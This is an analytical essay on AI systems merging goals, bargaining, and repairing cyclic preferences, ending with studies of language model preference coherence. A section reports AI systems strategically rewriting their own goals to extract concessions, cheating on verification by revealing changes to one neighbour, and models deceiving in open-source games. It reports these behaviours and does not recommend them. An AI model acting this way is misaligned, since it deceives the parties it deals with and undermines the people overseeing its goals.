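Critch and Russell prove a general rule for efficient joint agents, whose policy can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another. Such an agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party, and multiplies the party's weight by the probability those beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed.

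Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of rain at 90% and the other at 10%. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 once we rescale them to add up to one. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, they are about 0.99 and 0.01. If the agent divides the 100 units after the first rainy day, the better forecaster gets about 99 of them. Both parties would have welcomed this arrangement beforehand, because each expected an average utility of about 9.1 from it, compared with 7.1 from an equal split.

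But they can't both be right. Someone who thought red and green cakes equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, which is worse for both than sharing. Philippe Mongin, who showed that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ, called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022). Designers could make a joint agent that refused such bets, but builders that trust their own forecasts would each prefer one that accepted them.

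After rain the agent favours hospitals, and after a dry day it favours forest, although neither builder cares about the weather. No utility function over the final uses of the land fits that behaviour. Critch and Russell show that the agent still acts like a maximiser of expected utility that is unsure which party's world it is in and uses the starting weights as its probabilities. It is therefore coherent over a larger set of outcomes, but its ranking of hospitals against forest changes with what it observes. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

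Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Suppose two parties with equal weights have 100 units to share this year and 100 next year, and one of them values next year half as much as this year. The best plan splits this year's units equally and gives the patient party 80 of next year's. But when next year arrives, an agent that considered only the current situation would split the units equally again. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a joint agent for such parties needs rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

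### Changing goals to get a better deal

The parties might also change their goals before they negotiate. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an AI system could do better by its present utility function if it replaced that function with another. Everitt and colleagues' proof that agents preserve their goals doesn't cover this case, because other agents respond to the change. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both make the change, they get nothing.

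Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think a system will usually want to make such a change only if it cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. A system far more powerful than all other agents would have no reason to make it.

A series of goal changes can end badly for an AI system even if it agrees to each one. In one example, an AI that values only paperclips merges its goals with one that values thumbtacks, and both then value the two equally. They later meet a stronger AI that values thumbtacks and counts paperclips as bad, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their merged goals, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating make up for the lost paperclips. The first AI now counts paperclips as bad, though they were all it originally valued. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that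 was worse by its original goal, but its partner would then have had less reason to trust it.

They expect AI systems to converge on nearly the same utility function only in a very harsh environment. Many systems, all with the same technology, must compete for resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind must be fatal, and the systems must fail to coordinate to limit the competition. Each would then give up almost all of its original goals in favour of whatever helps it influence the others. Even then, they might not converge. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, both kinds can survive.

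The last of these conditions seems the hardest to meet. If AI systems can inspect one another's goals well enough to make these changes worthwhile, they can probably also check an agreement not to make them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström accept that such checks would make the agreement more stable, though a system could still cheat by showing a change to only one neighbour.

Changing a goal can also make threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that attracts threats away from what Bob cares about. If the agent is as keen to stop Alice from burning $100 as it is to stop the adverts, she can threaten to burn the money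 instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

The team used 101 scenarios to test four ways of giving language models this goal. Training the model on examples worked much better than just explaining the goal to it. So did having the model translate the new threat into the ordinary one, then answer that in a separate conversation. The translation method also had the fewest side effects. The training used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The goal protects Bob only if Alice believes that the agent has it.

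### Can the parties trust the merger?

A party can gain by lying in the negotiation. In the second row of the bargaining table, the weaker party would keep only 4 units if the talks failed. If it could convince the other party that it would keep 25, its share of the deal would rise from 36 to 50. A party might also misreport its utility function, or promise to hand over resources and keep some back.

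AI systems might solve this by reading each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. They can sustain cooperation if both submit the same program and it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but even a trivial difference between their programs would prevent this.

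Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust its successor's proofs, but it can help separate systems cooperate. Suppose two programs each cooperate exactly when they can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it, and both would cooperate. The programs' rules of proof are enough to prove that conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem they are also enough to prove that both cooperate. Given enough time to search, the programs find this proof and cooperate, even if their code is different.

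*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which simple programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Real systems usually have only partial access to each other. One company's AI might be able to question another's without seeing the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that language models in open-source games have shown both cooperation and deception.

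Tim Freeman suggested that the parties could build the successor together. Each would watch the other throughout, check that the new agent runs the agreed code, and then hand over its resources and shut down. This works well if the code contains a utility function that both can read. If the successor is a trained neural network, they could watch every step of training and still not know its preferences.

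A party that has lost a bet over the weather has good reason to abandon the deal, but Critch and Russell's results are useful only if the parties stay committed after the bets are settled. If both parties shut down after building a joint successor, neither can back out, but they also can't correct a mistake in the successor's goals. If they can't agree on a joint system, each may build its own. Critch and Russell worry that nations in this position would race each other and have less time to make their systems safe.

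### Alternatives to a weighted sum

A weighted sum can be a poor compromise even when everyone is honest. Suppose each party's utility is the number of units it gets, rather than the square root of that number. The joint agent then gives all 100 units to the party with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all ways of dividing them, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets all 100. The parties could toss a coin first and build an agent for the winner, but the loser would want to back out.

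Scott Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, raises each party's expected utility to the power of that party's weight and multiplies the results, instead of adding the utilities. An agent that maximizes this product divides the units 70 to 30 when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. With equal weights and fallbacks of zero, it follows Nash's rule.

This violates the independence axiom. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, will move to California if Bob gets a job there, which has an 80% chance. Otherwise, they will choose between Boston and Atlanta. We can give the cities some numbers:

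| | Boston | Atlanta | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 6 | 1 | 10 |

If California weren't possible, they would choose Boston, since its product of 1 × 6 is more than Atlanta's 4 × 1. With California possible, falling back on Boston gives Alice an average of 1 and Bob 9.2, for a product of 9.2. Falling back on Atlanta gives them 1.6 and 8.2, for a product of about 13.1. They plan on Atlanta because Bob already does so well from the chance of California. If the job falls through, they stick to the plan, so nobody can charge them for switching to Boston.

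A commenter objected that we can restore ordinary coherence by treating "Atlanta after Bob missed a job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". That's true, but the couple's choice between the two cities then depends on something that could have happened but didn't. An agent that added the utilities with fixed weights would choose the same city in both situations. Garrabrant's rule sacrifices this consistency for fairness, a tradeoff the parties to a merger might well want.

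*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) also uses multiplication. It represents each agent by the probabilities the agent gives to outcomes, and treats the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the agent's utility for that outcome. Suppose one agent gives hospitals 90%, forest 8% and telescopes 2%, while another gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. If we multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale, we get about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. Each agent's average utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, so both gain by merging. If we average the probabilities instead, each agent's utility falls to −0.417.

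Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without hurting others, and that the same is true of multiplying when there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can benefit everyone, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this. Our two agents gain because they already agree about hospitals, and the merged agent is even more likely to build them. In this model, builders that want completely different things are less likely to all benefit.

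Richard Ngo doubts that a merged agent needs a single utility function. In *Coalitional agency*, he describes agents whose goals act like members of a coalition, keeping bargains even after some members become much cleverer than others. He compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power. He isn't sure what would make these bargains binding. One possibility is that if an agent breaks its past self's promises, it can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Ngo admits the idea is speculative, and *Hierarchical Agency* argues that nobody yet has good mathematics for agents made of other agents.

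In later work, Ngo suggests that the parties could agree on a way of making decisions that each does best by following honestly. They could vote, divide up responsibilities, or let one party cut the land in two and the other choose a half. None of these methods requires anyone to know another party's utility function, but they can be wasteful. Suppose the land has 50 city plots and 50 valley plots, the hospital system wants only city plots, and the forest system wants only valley plots. If the hospital system cuts and plays it safe by putting 25 plots of each kind in each half, each system gets 25 plots it wants, when each could have had 50.

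One critic replied that two AI systems should always choose an efficient merger, which would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered that the ideal merger might give one party complete control, on the understanding that it would look after the other's interests. The second party would be foolish to agree, because the first would have no reason to keep its word. Both points seem right. The parties will probably build a single maximiser if they can verify everything, but otherwise they may sensibly accept some inefficiency to keep some power of their own.

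AI systems could also share control gradually. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of the AI model Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the first copy controls a company-like organisation and the second wants to help run it, the first can grant it limited permissions that expire after a set time. The first would probably give broad powers only to agents it was confident had goals close to its own.

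The prospect of merging may even push systems to become coherent when they would otherwise stay incoherent. Another commenter on Ngo's work argued that if agents with utility functions can merge easily, other agents will want utility functions too, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it, and might acquire them before understanding what they really want. Ngo replied that merging depends more on having goals that other parties can easily read than on maximising expected utility. Companies can merge partly because shareholder value is a fairly simple aim, and a dictator could join an alliance more easily than a divided democracy could. The system with cyclic preferences might therefore pick a simple ranking of hospitals, forest and telescopes just because its neighbours could check it.

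## Do arbitrary starting details decide the end state?

A system that adopts a ranking because its neighbours can check it still has to pick one of the six possible rankings of hospitals, forest and telescopes. Two kinds of accident could affect its choice. One comes from the human designers, who decided what the system learned from and what earned it rewards. If they had decided slightly differently, it might never have preferred telescopes to hospitals. The other comes from how and when the system repairs its preferences or specifies a successor's goal, because its existing preferences may not determine the method or the timing.

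The designers also influence how the system makes repairs, so the two aren't completely separate. But people can test a system's preferences before giving it any land, and the repair may happen years later. Testers who found the cycle and thought it harmless couldn't tell from the cycle alone how the system would eventually break it.

### Breaking one cycle

If the system holds its three preferences equally strongly, it can break the cycle by dropping any one of them:

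| Preference it drops | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| Telescopes over hospitals | Hospitals, forest, telescopes |
| Hospitals over forest | Forest, telescopes, hospitals |
| Forest over telescopes | Telescopes, hospitals, forest |

Each repair costs the system one preference, and each puts a different use of the land first.

If the preferences differ in strength, the system has more information for choosing a ranking. Suppose it would pay $6 million to replace forest with hospitals, $2 million to replace telescopes with forest, and $1 million to replace hospitals with telescopes. It could drop the weakest preference and rank hospitals first, forest second, and telescopes third.

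In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) describe a different method, HodgeRank, which they tried on viewers' ratings of films. It gives each option a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible, measured by the sum of squared errors. When every pair has been compared and all comparisons count equally, an option's score is its total margin over the others divided by the number of options. Hospitals beat forest by 6 and lose to telescopes by 1, so they score (6 − 1)/3 = 5/3. Forest scores (2 − 6)/3 = −4/3, and telescopes score (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The ranking is now hospitals, telescopes, forest.

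This overrules two of the system's preferences, where the first method overruled only one. Forest comes last because it loses so heavily to hospitals, even though it beats telescopes directly. The errors show what the method has done:

| Preference | Strength | Difference between scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals over forest | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Forest over telescopes | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Telescopes over hospitals | 1 | −2 | 3 |

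The three strengths add up to 9 around the cycle, and the method spreads this inconsistency evenly, as an error of 3 in each preference. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the errors to measure how far to trust the ranking. Here the squared errors add up to 27 and the squared strengths to 41, so the cycle accounts for about two thirds of the total. When the cyclic part is this large, they see no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle. If the three strengths were equal, every option would score zero and there would be no ranking. The system would then be coherent but indifferent, and it would cover all the land with telescopes if they were a dollar cheaper than the other options.

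A small change to the method can also affect the end state. Jiang and colleagues discuss adding up the errors without squaring them, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. For the strengths 6, 2 and 1, the smallest possible total error is then 9, and the system can reach it with hospitals, forest or telescopes first.

The methods can also disagree about first place, which may be the only place that matters much if the system can build its first choice everywhere. If the strengths are 3, 6 and 2, dropping the weakest preference still puts hospitals first, but least squares puts forest first, with a score of 1 against 1/3 for hospitals and −4/3 for telescopes. For rankings that come from votes, Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin proved in 2000 that the only limit on how far the corresponding two methods can disagree is that each must rank the other's first choice above the other's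 last choice.

### Larger sets of preferences

With three options, the system can easily try every ranking, but finding the smallest repair gets much harder as the number of options grows. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each option has an arrow to every option it beats, and the aim is to remove as few arrows as possible so that no path along the remaining arrows leads back to its start. *Minimum Weighted Feedback Arc Sets* (2024) deals with the version where arrows have strengths and the aim is to minimize the total strength removed.

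Both versions are NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Alon proved in *Ranking tournaments* that the problem is still NP-hard when every pair of options has been compared. Checking every ranking of just 20 options at a billion per second would take about 77 years. Cleverer methods can handle 20 options, but they too become too slow to use as the number of options grows.

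The system could settle for a good approximation. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006), in *How to rank with few errors*, found an efficient way to overrule close to the fewest preferences possible when every pair has been compared, as in a chess tournament where everyone has played everyone. This limits how many preferences the system gives up, but two rankings that overrule nearly the same number can have different winners. A system might also use least squares just because it is much faster to compute. Limited computing power could then affect what happens to the land.

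*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* measures how often the smallest repair to a set of preferences could produce more than one ranking. It counts the complete rankings that are tied for closest to the original preferences, where distance is the number of preferences added or removed. Across all possible patterns of preference, the average was 2.6 closest rankings for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. With five options, only about one pattern in ten had a single closest ranking. In random samples, the average was about 18 for six options and 36 for seven, so it roughly doubles with each extra option.

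These patterns include gaps as well as cycles, and gaps can leave more rankings equally close to the system's preferences. A system with no preferences among five options is equally close to all 120 possible rankings. But the count treats every pattern as equally likely, and a trained system's preferences are probably much more orderly than a random pattern.

Some preferences do survive. Suppose the system prefers everything in one group of options to everything in another. The essay proves that the smallest repair always keeps the first group above the second, whatever it changes within each group. So if the system prefers hospitals, forest and telescopes to a toxic waste dump, the dump stays last. Least squares also kept the first group above the second for every pattern of up to five options when all the preferences had equal strength.

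When preferences differ in strength, least squares can reverse some of them, even if they contain no cycle. Suppose a system would pay $10 million to replace forest with hospitals, but only $1 million to replace the dump with either. It ranks hospitals first, forest second and the dump last. But least squares gives forest a score of (1 − 10)/3 = −3 and the dump a score of (−1 − 1)/3 = −2/3, so a system that used this method to make its prices consistent would come to prefer the dump to forest.

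A system may also hold general preferences that each cover many comparisons, and then it isn't obvious what "smallest" means. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study two definitions. One counts the general preferences that get dropped, and the other counts the comparisons that change as a result. We can restate their example using the land:

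1. Hospitals are better than forest, wherever each of them is.
2. In the city, a hospital is better than a forest.
3. For forests, the city is better than the valley.
4. For anything, the valley is better than the city.
5. On any given site, forest is better than a hospital.

Dropping preferences 3 and 5 removes every cycle, and so does dropping 4 and 5. These repairs are equally good under the first definition. Dropping 3 and 5 is better under the second, because preference 3 affects only forests while preference 4 affects hospitals too. A system that drops 3 and 5 wants a hospital in the valley, while one that drops 4 and 5 wants a hospital but has no preference about where. Rauer and colleagues show that finding either kind of smallest repair is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as finding the feedback arc set.

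### The date of the repair

A system can also get different results by using the same method on different days. Suppose it values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and it can choose between 10 acres of new forest on day 10 and 15 acres on day 11.

| Day | 10 acres on day 10 | 15 acres on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
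| 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

If the system makes its current ranking permanent on day 0, it commits itself to waiting for the 15 acres. If it does so on day 10, it takes the 10 acres. Day 9 is the turning point, so finishing the repair two days late could mean a third less forest. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and experimenters have found it in people and pigeons. The choice wouldn't depend on the day if the system discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay.

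The order in which a system considers its options can have a similar effect. Suppose the system with the cycle compares two uses of the land, keeps the one it prefers, and compares that with the third. The option it considers last always wins. If it starts with hospitals and forest, it keeps hospitals, and then telescopes beat hospitals. If it starts with forest and telescopes, it keeps forest, and then hospitals beat forest. A system that repairs one conflict at a time may not even finish with a ranking, as in Grace's example with the pears and oranges.

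### Would different builders make the same successor?

Some people who expect incoherent systems to build coherent successors think the builders' quirks may matter less than these examples suggest. A builder without coherent preferences must work some out, using a process that suits the job. Capable builders might therefore settle on similar processes, as engineers in different countries design similar bridges. If so, developing coherence late is an advantage, because the goal depends more on a careful process and less on what the builder happened to want first.

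But builders that share a process may still put different preferences into it. Suppose one builder's preferences have strengths 6, 2 and 1, another's have strengths 3, 6 and 2, and both builders use least squares. The first builds a successor that puts hospitals first, and the second builds one that puts forest first. Sharing a method removes arbitrary differences in method, but the successors still depend on arbitrary details of how each builder was designed. When several builders combine their goals, their bargaining weights also depend on arbitrary details. All builders would end up with the same goal only if the process ignored most of what they wanted or added something that outweighed it.

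Whether the goal has diminishing returns also affects how much a small accident matters. Suppose a successor gives hospitals a weight of 0.52 and forest 0.48, and could easily have got the reverse. If each additional acre of either is worth as much as the last, the successor uses all the land for hospitals. If the value of each grows with the square root of its area, it gives 54% of the land to hospitals and 46% to forest. Reversing the weights would change the use of all the land in the first case, but only 8% of it in the second.

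### Forces that could wash out the starting point

One participant in an online discussion started from the claim that no systematic force acts on an AI's most basic goals, but ended up with six exceptions. These forces affect the starting details in very different ways.

Arbitrary starting details can affect the end state in two ways. If a system's preferences conflict, some may come to override others, but the result is still a mixture of its original preferences. Human programmers can also shut a system down and edit it, so their choices can affect the outcome again.

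A third force removes self-defeating preferences. If a system wants its neighbours to trust it, but they would trust it only if it didn't care about being trusted, it has a reason to get rid of that preference. This probably affects few preferences.

The other three could bring systems with different starting points closer together. If AI systems copy themselves and compete, goals that lead to more copies become more common. Random changes also favour goals that many arrangements of a system's internal settings would produce. Suppose the settings drift among a million equally likely arrangements, and 900,000 of them make the system want forest while the rest make it want hospitals. In the long run, it will want forest 90% of the time, wherever it started. This holds only if nothing resists the drift. A system that foresees the change and judges it by its present goals would try to prevent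 it, but a system that hasn't settled its goals may have no reason to.

Finally, systems that program successors will tend to give them goals that are easy to write down, test and reason about. This force seems the most relevant to builders, because a builder that wants a reliable successor has to be able to check it. Suppose one builder cares about people's health and another about the beauty of the landscape, and both find these hard to specify. Each might settle for a successor that maximises the number of trees, since trees clean the air, look nice and are easy to count. The two successors would have the same goal, even though their builders wanted different things and neither wanted trees most.

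So convergence needn't be good news, because although it would make the designers' quirks less important, it might do so by favouring goals that nobody chose. The preference for simplicity in Ngo's account of value systematization has the same effect, and conservatism counteracts it by keeping the system closer to where it began.

### Does intelligence favour particular goals?

Greater intelligence would be another force of this kind if every sufficiently intelligent system discovered the same best goal, since the starting details then wouldn't matter in the end. Under the orthogonality thesis, this doesn't have to happen. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states it as the claim that an agent could have any goal and any level of intelligence. The strong form adds that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

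Arbital supports this with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and search for plans that produce more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way.

This is a good argument that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show which agents we should expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating the possibility of an unfriendly AI as if it showed that one was likely. For the system with the land, the thesis means that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that its quirks will disappear, though they might disappear for other reasons.

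In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that becoming more intelligent changes a system's values without determining them completely. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

One of her arguments is that coherence takes intelligence. Calculating expected utility exactly is too much work in a complicated world, so less intelligent systems will have values that are far from coherent. Money pumps are a reason to think very intelligent systems will come close. If that's right, values and intelligence aren't independent. But money pumps give a system much less reason to fill gaps in its preferences than to remove cycles, and a system that becomes coherent could still adopt any of many rankings. We can therefore learn more from this argument about the form of the final preferences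 than about their content.

Another argument is that values depend on how a system understands the world. "Paperclip" is a useful category for an office worker, but a system that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics would have to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips, and its old goal may not determine the answer. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry old values over to a new picture of the world. This is another way the end state could depend on an accident of timing, since a system that fixes its goal before a scientific discovery may fix quite a different goal from one that waits.

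Taylor also doubts that we can separate the part of a mind that learns from the part that holds its values. Suppose one system gives a flood a 1/2 chance, and another gives it a 2/3 chance but cares half as much about everything that would happen in a flood. The second system's expected utility for every action is two thirds of the first's, so they always make the same choices. Since we can't tell from behaviour alone which differences are in the beliefs and which are in the values, she thinks learning is unlikely to change only the beliefs. That conclusion seems hasty, because two designs can behave alike even if one of them stores its utility function separately and never changes it. Taylor herself considers her argument here weaker than the one about coherence.

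People who think longest about ethics provide some evidence for her view. They often give up intuitions that don't fit together, and may accept conclusions that most people find strange. It's hard to describe this as learning new facts while their values stay the same.

Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", which is close to full convergence, but admits it is unclear what quantity the guess describes. Even a small angle could make the starting details important, just as a boat three degrees off course misses its destination by about 52 kilometres after travelling 1,000. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, replied that if advanced AI systems don't all end up with the same values, and we could accept only some of those values, then it matters as much as ever which ones they get.

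### Selection for intelligence

In 2026 the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace argued for much stronger convergence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, and that intelligence needn't make a system kind. But it predicts that competition will favour systems that pursue intelligence itself, because intelligence helps with every other task, so what began as a means would become a goal in its own right.

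A system that wants paperclips has to keep translating its goal into new concepts as it learns, and has to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. A rival that doesn't have to do this could use the same effort to grow. The essay also cites human history as an example. Evolution gave people a drive to explore the next valley, and once they were clever enough, they built telescopes to map the early universe.

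Critics objected that this isn't an argument against orthogonality. They read even the strong form of the thesis as a claim about what a designer with a deep understanding of minds could build, and they said nobody thinks competition favours all goals equally. They seem right about the thesis as Arbital states it, but the effects of competition matter more for predicting the end state.

The effect of slightly slower growth depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, and the other grows by a factor of 1.98 because it spends a little effort on preserving its goal. After 10 years, the slower system has about 47% of the total. After 100 years it would have only 27%, but the systems would have run out of things to claim long before then, since each would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^29. A slight disadvantage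 therefore changes little in a short race for unclaimed resources. It matters more if the systems go on fighting over what they already hold.

One of them might also win outright and prevent any further competition. The essay accepts that this is a strong objection, but replies that keeping control forever is very demanding, since the winner has to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it can't fully predict. That gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but it could do all of this to protect its paperclips. The essay also argues that such a capable system would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. As one commenter pointed out, noticing this needn't change anything, just as people who know that evolution gave them their love for their children go on loving them.

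Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence, since ants thrive with little of it. The commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple AI systems that replicated using few resources and copied each other's useful methods might beat a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

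Even if lumpenspace is right, two systems devoted to more intelligence could still use the land very differently, because there are endless kinds of mathematics to explore and many ways to build a mind. The essay lists findings that would count against lumpenspace's view, such as self-modifying systems reliably protecting whatever goals they started with.

### Extrapolating human values

Designers might try to keep their own quirks out of an AI's goal. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The designers would specify this process, and the process would determine the goal. Ideally, two teams with different opinions about hospitals and forests could run it and get the same answer.

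Critics doubt that it would give a single answer, for much the same reasons that a cycle doesn't. Someone's conclusions might depend on which arguments they heard first, or on their mood. Ngo points out that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so the designers would have to choose one, and their choice could affect the result. Carlsmith asks whether different people's values would agree even after ideal reflection. Two people who want similar things in ordinary life may want very different things once they can rearrange whole planets, because small differences grow when each pursues their values to the limit.

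Supporters have replied that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This helps if the agreement covers the important decisions. Another reply is that the process is sensitive to details, but that this may be acceptable. For example, a thousand copies of a thoughtful person could live together comfortably for as long as they like, and let the AI act only when a large majority supports a plan. A slightly different version of this arrangement might choose a different future. Someone could still be happy to pick a version at random, because they would expect any of these futures to be far better than one produced by an arbitrary goal.

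The same is true of the system with the land. If its repair method, or the day it makes the repair, determines only whether it puts hospitals, forest or telescopes first, most people could live with the result. They would have much more to worry about if such accidental details could also make it put the waste dump first.

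## What do current AI systems show?

Researchers can already look for cycles, gaps and shifts in the choices of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, even though no AI system controls land and factories on the scale of the imaginary one. Most of the evidence comes from asking a model to choose between two options, thousands of times. A model can answer consistently without pursuing any particular goal when it works, so researchers need to test its answers and its behaviour separately.

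### Do preferences become more coherent as models improve?

The best-known study is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers can vary, they repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

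They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. To allow for the variation, they gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a hospital has a mean of 1, a forest has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1/2, the model picks the hospital Φ(1) of the time, or about 84%.

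As models became more capable, the curves predicted their choices better and cycles became rarer. In random sets of three outcomes, the largest models had a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce one 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

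One trend points away from coherence. The team had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, under which a preference between two future sums can reverse as their dates approach. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones.

Critics questioned the wording of the questions. The original results suggested that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. One critic reran the comparison and got a ratio of about six with the original wording, but 1.7 with a question that spelled out who would die under each option. The original wording may have sounded like a question about which news the model would rather hear. A member of the original team agreed that the models don't have one utility function for every setting, and said that the ratios moved closer to 1 when models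 reasoned before answering.

In its own checks, the team found that rankings changed little across seven languages, different labels for the options, and small changes in phrasing. So the order of a model's preferences seems more stable than their strengths. A system that tried to repair a cycle in its preferences by dropping the weakest one would then have a problem, because a change of wording could change which one was weakest.

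The order of the options affects models' choices too. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the one labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average the choices over both orders, so always choosing A counts as an even split, and utility functions then fit the choices much better.

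But researchers can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap with a forced choice unless they also improve one option slightly and ask again. The study measured completeness by how decisively models chose, so it doesn't show that larger models have fewer gaps.

### One ranking or several?

The remaining inconsistencies could be noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models that anyone can download. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, how funny jokes are, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

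Suppose a model usually picks A over B and B over C. If its choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, it would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every case, and still did when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

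Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of these:

- hospitals, forest, telescopes
- forest, telescopes, hospitals
- telescopes, hospitals, forest

It will pick hospitals over forest, forest over telescopes, and telescopes over hospitals, each two thirds of the time. Three directors can produce the same cycle by voting.

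A mixture of rankings often predicted a model's new choices better than a single ranking did. In the runaway car task, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. But for jokes, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had about three rankings, so a model can be consistent about one subject and not another.

If this is right, a model's preferences can form a cycle even though none of its rankings contains a mistake. To become coherent, the model would have to choose one ranking or combine them, much as Wentworth's committee does. However, the evidence is only about behaviour, and nobody has found the separate rankings inside these models.

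The models in that study were fairly small. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Peter Salib, who argued that AI systems would hesitate to build successors, helped supervise the project.) Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start the one it chose, so its choice had a consequence.

When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some weak models mostly chose an option by its position, first or second, which creates cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. When the tasks were professional work, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

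Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a model that picks options by their position is incoherent whatever the reason. That follows from the definition, but a habit of picking the first option is different from a conflict between the model's preferences, and a developer might remove the habit without changing the model's values. The evidence that cycles become rarer is fairly good for stated preferences and for questions, but weak for longer tasks.

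### Do these preferences guide what models do?

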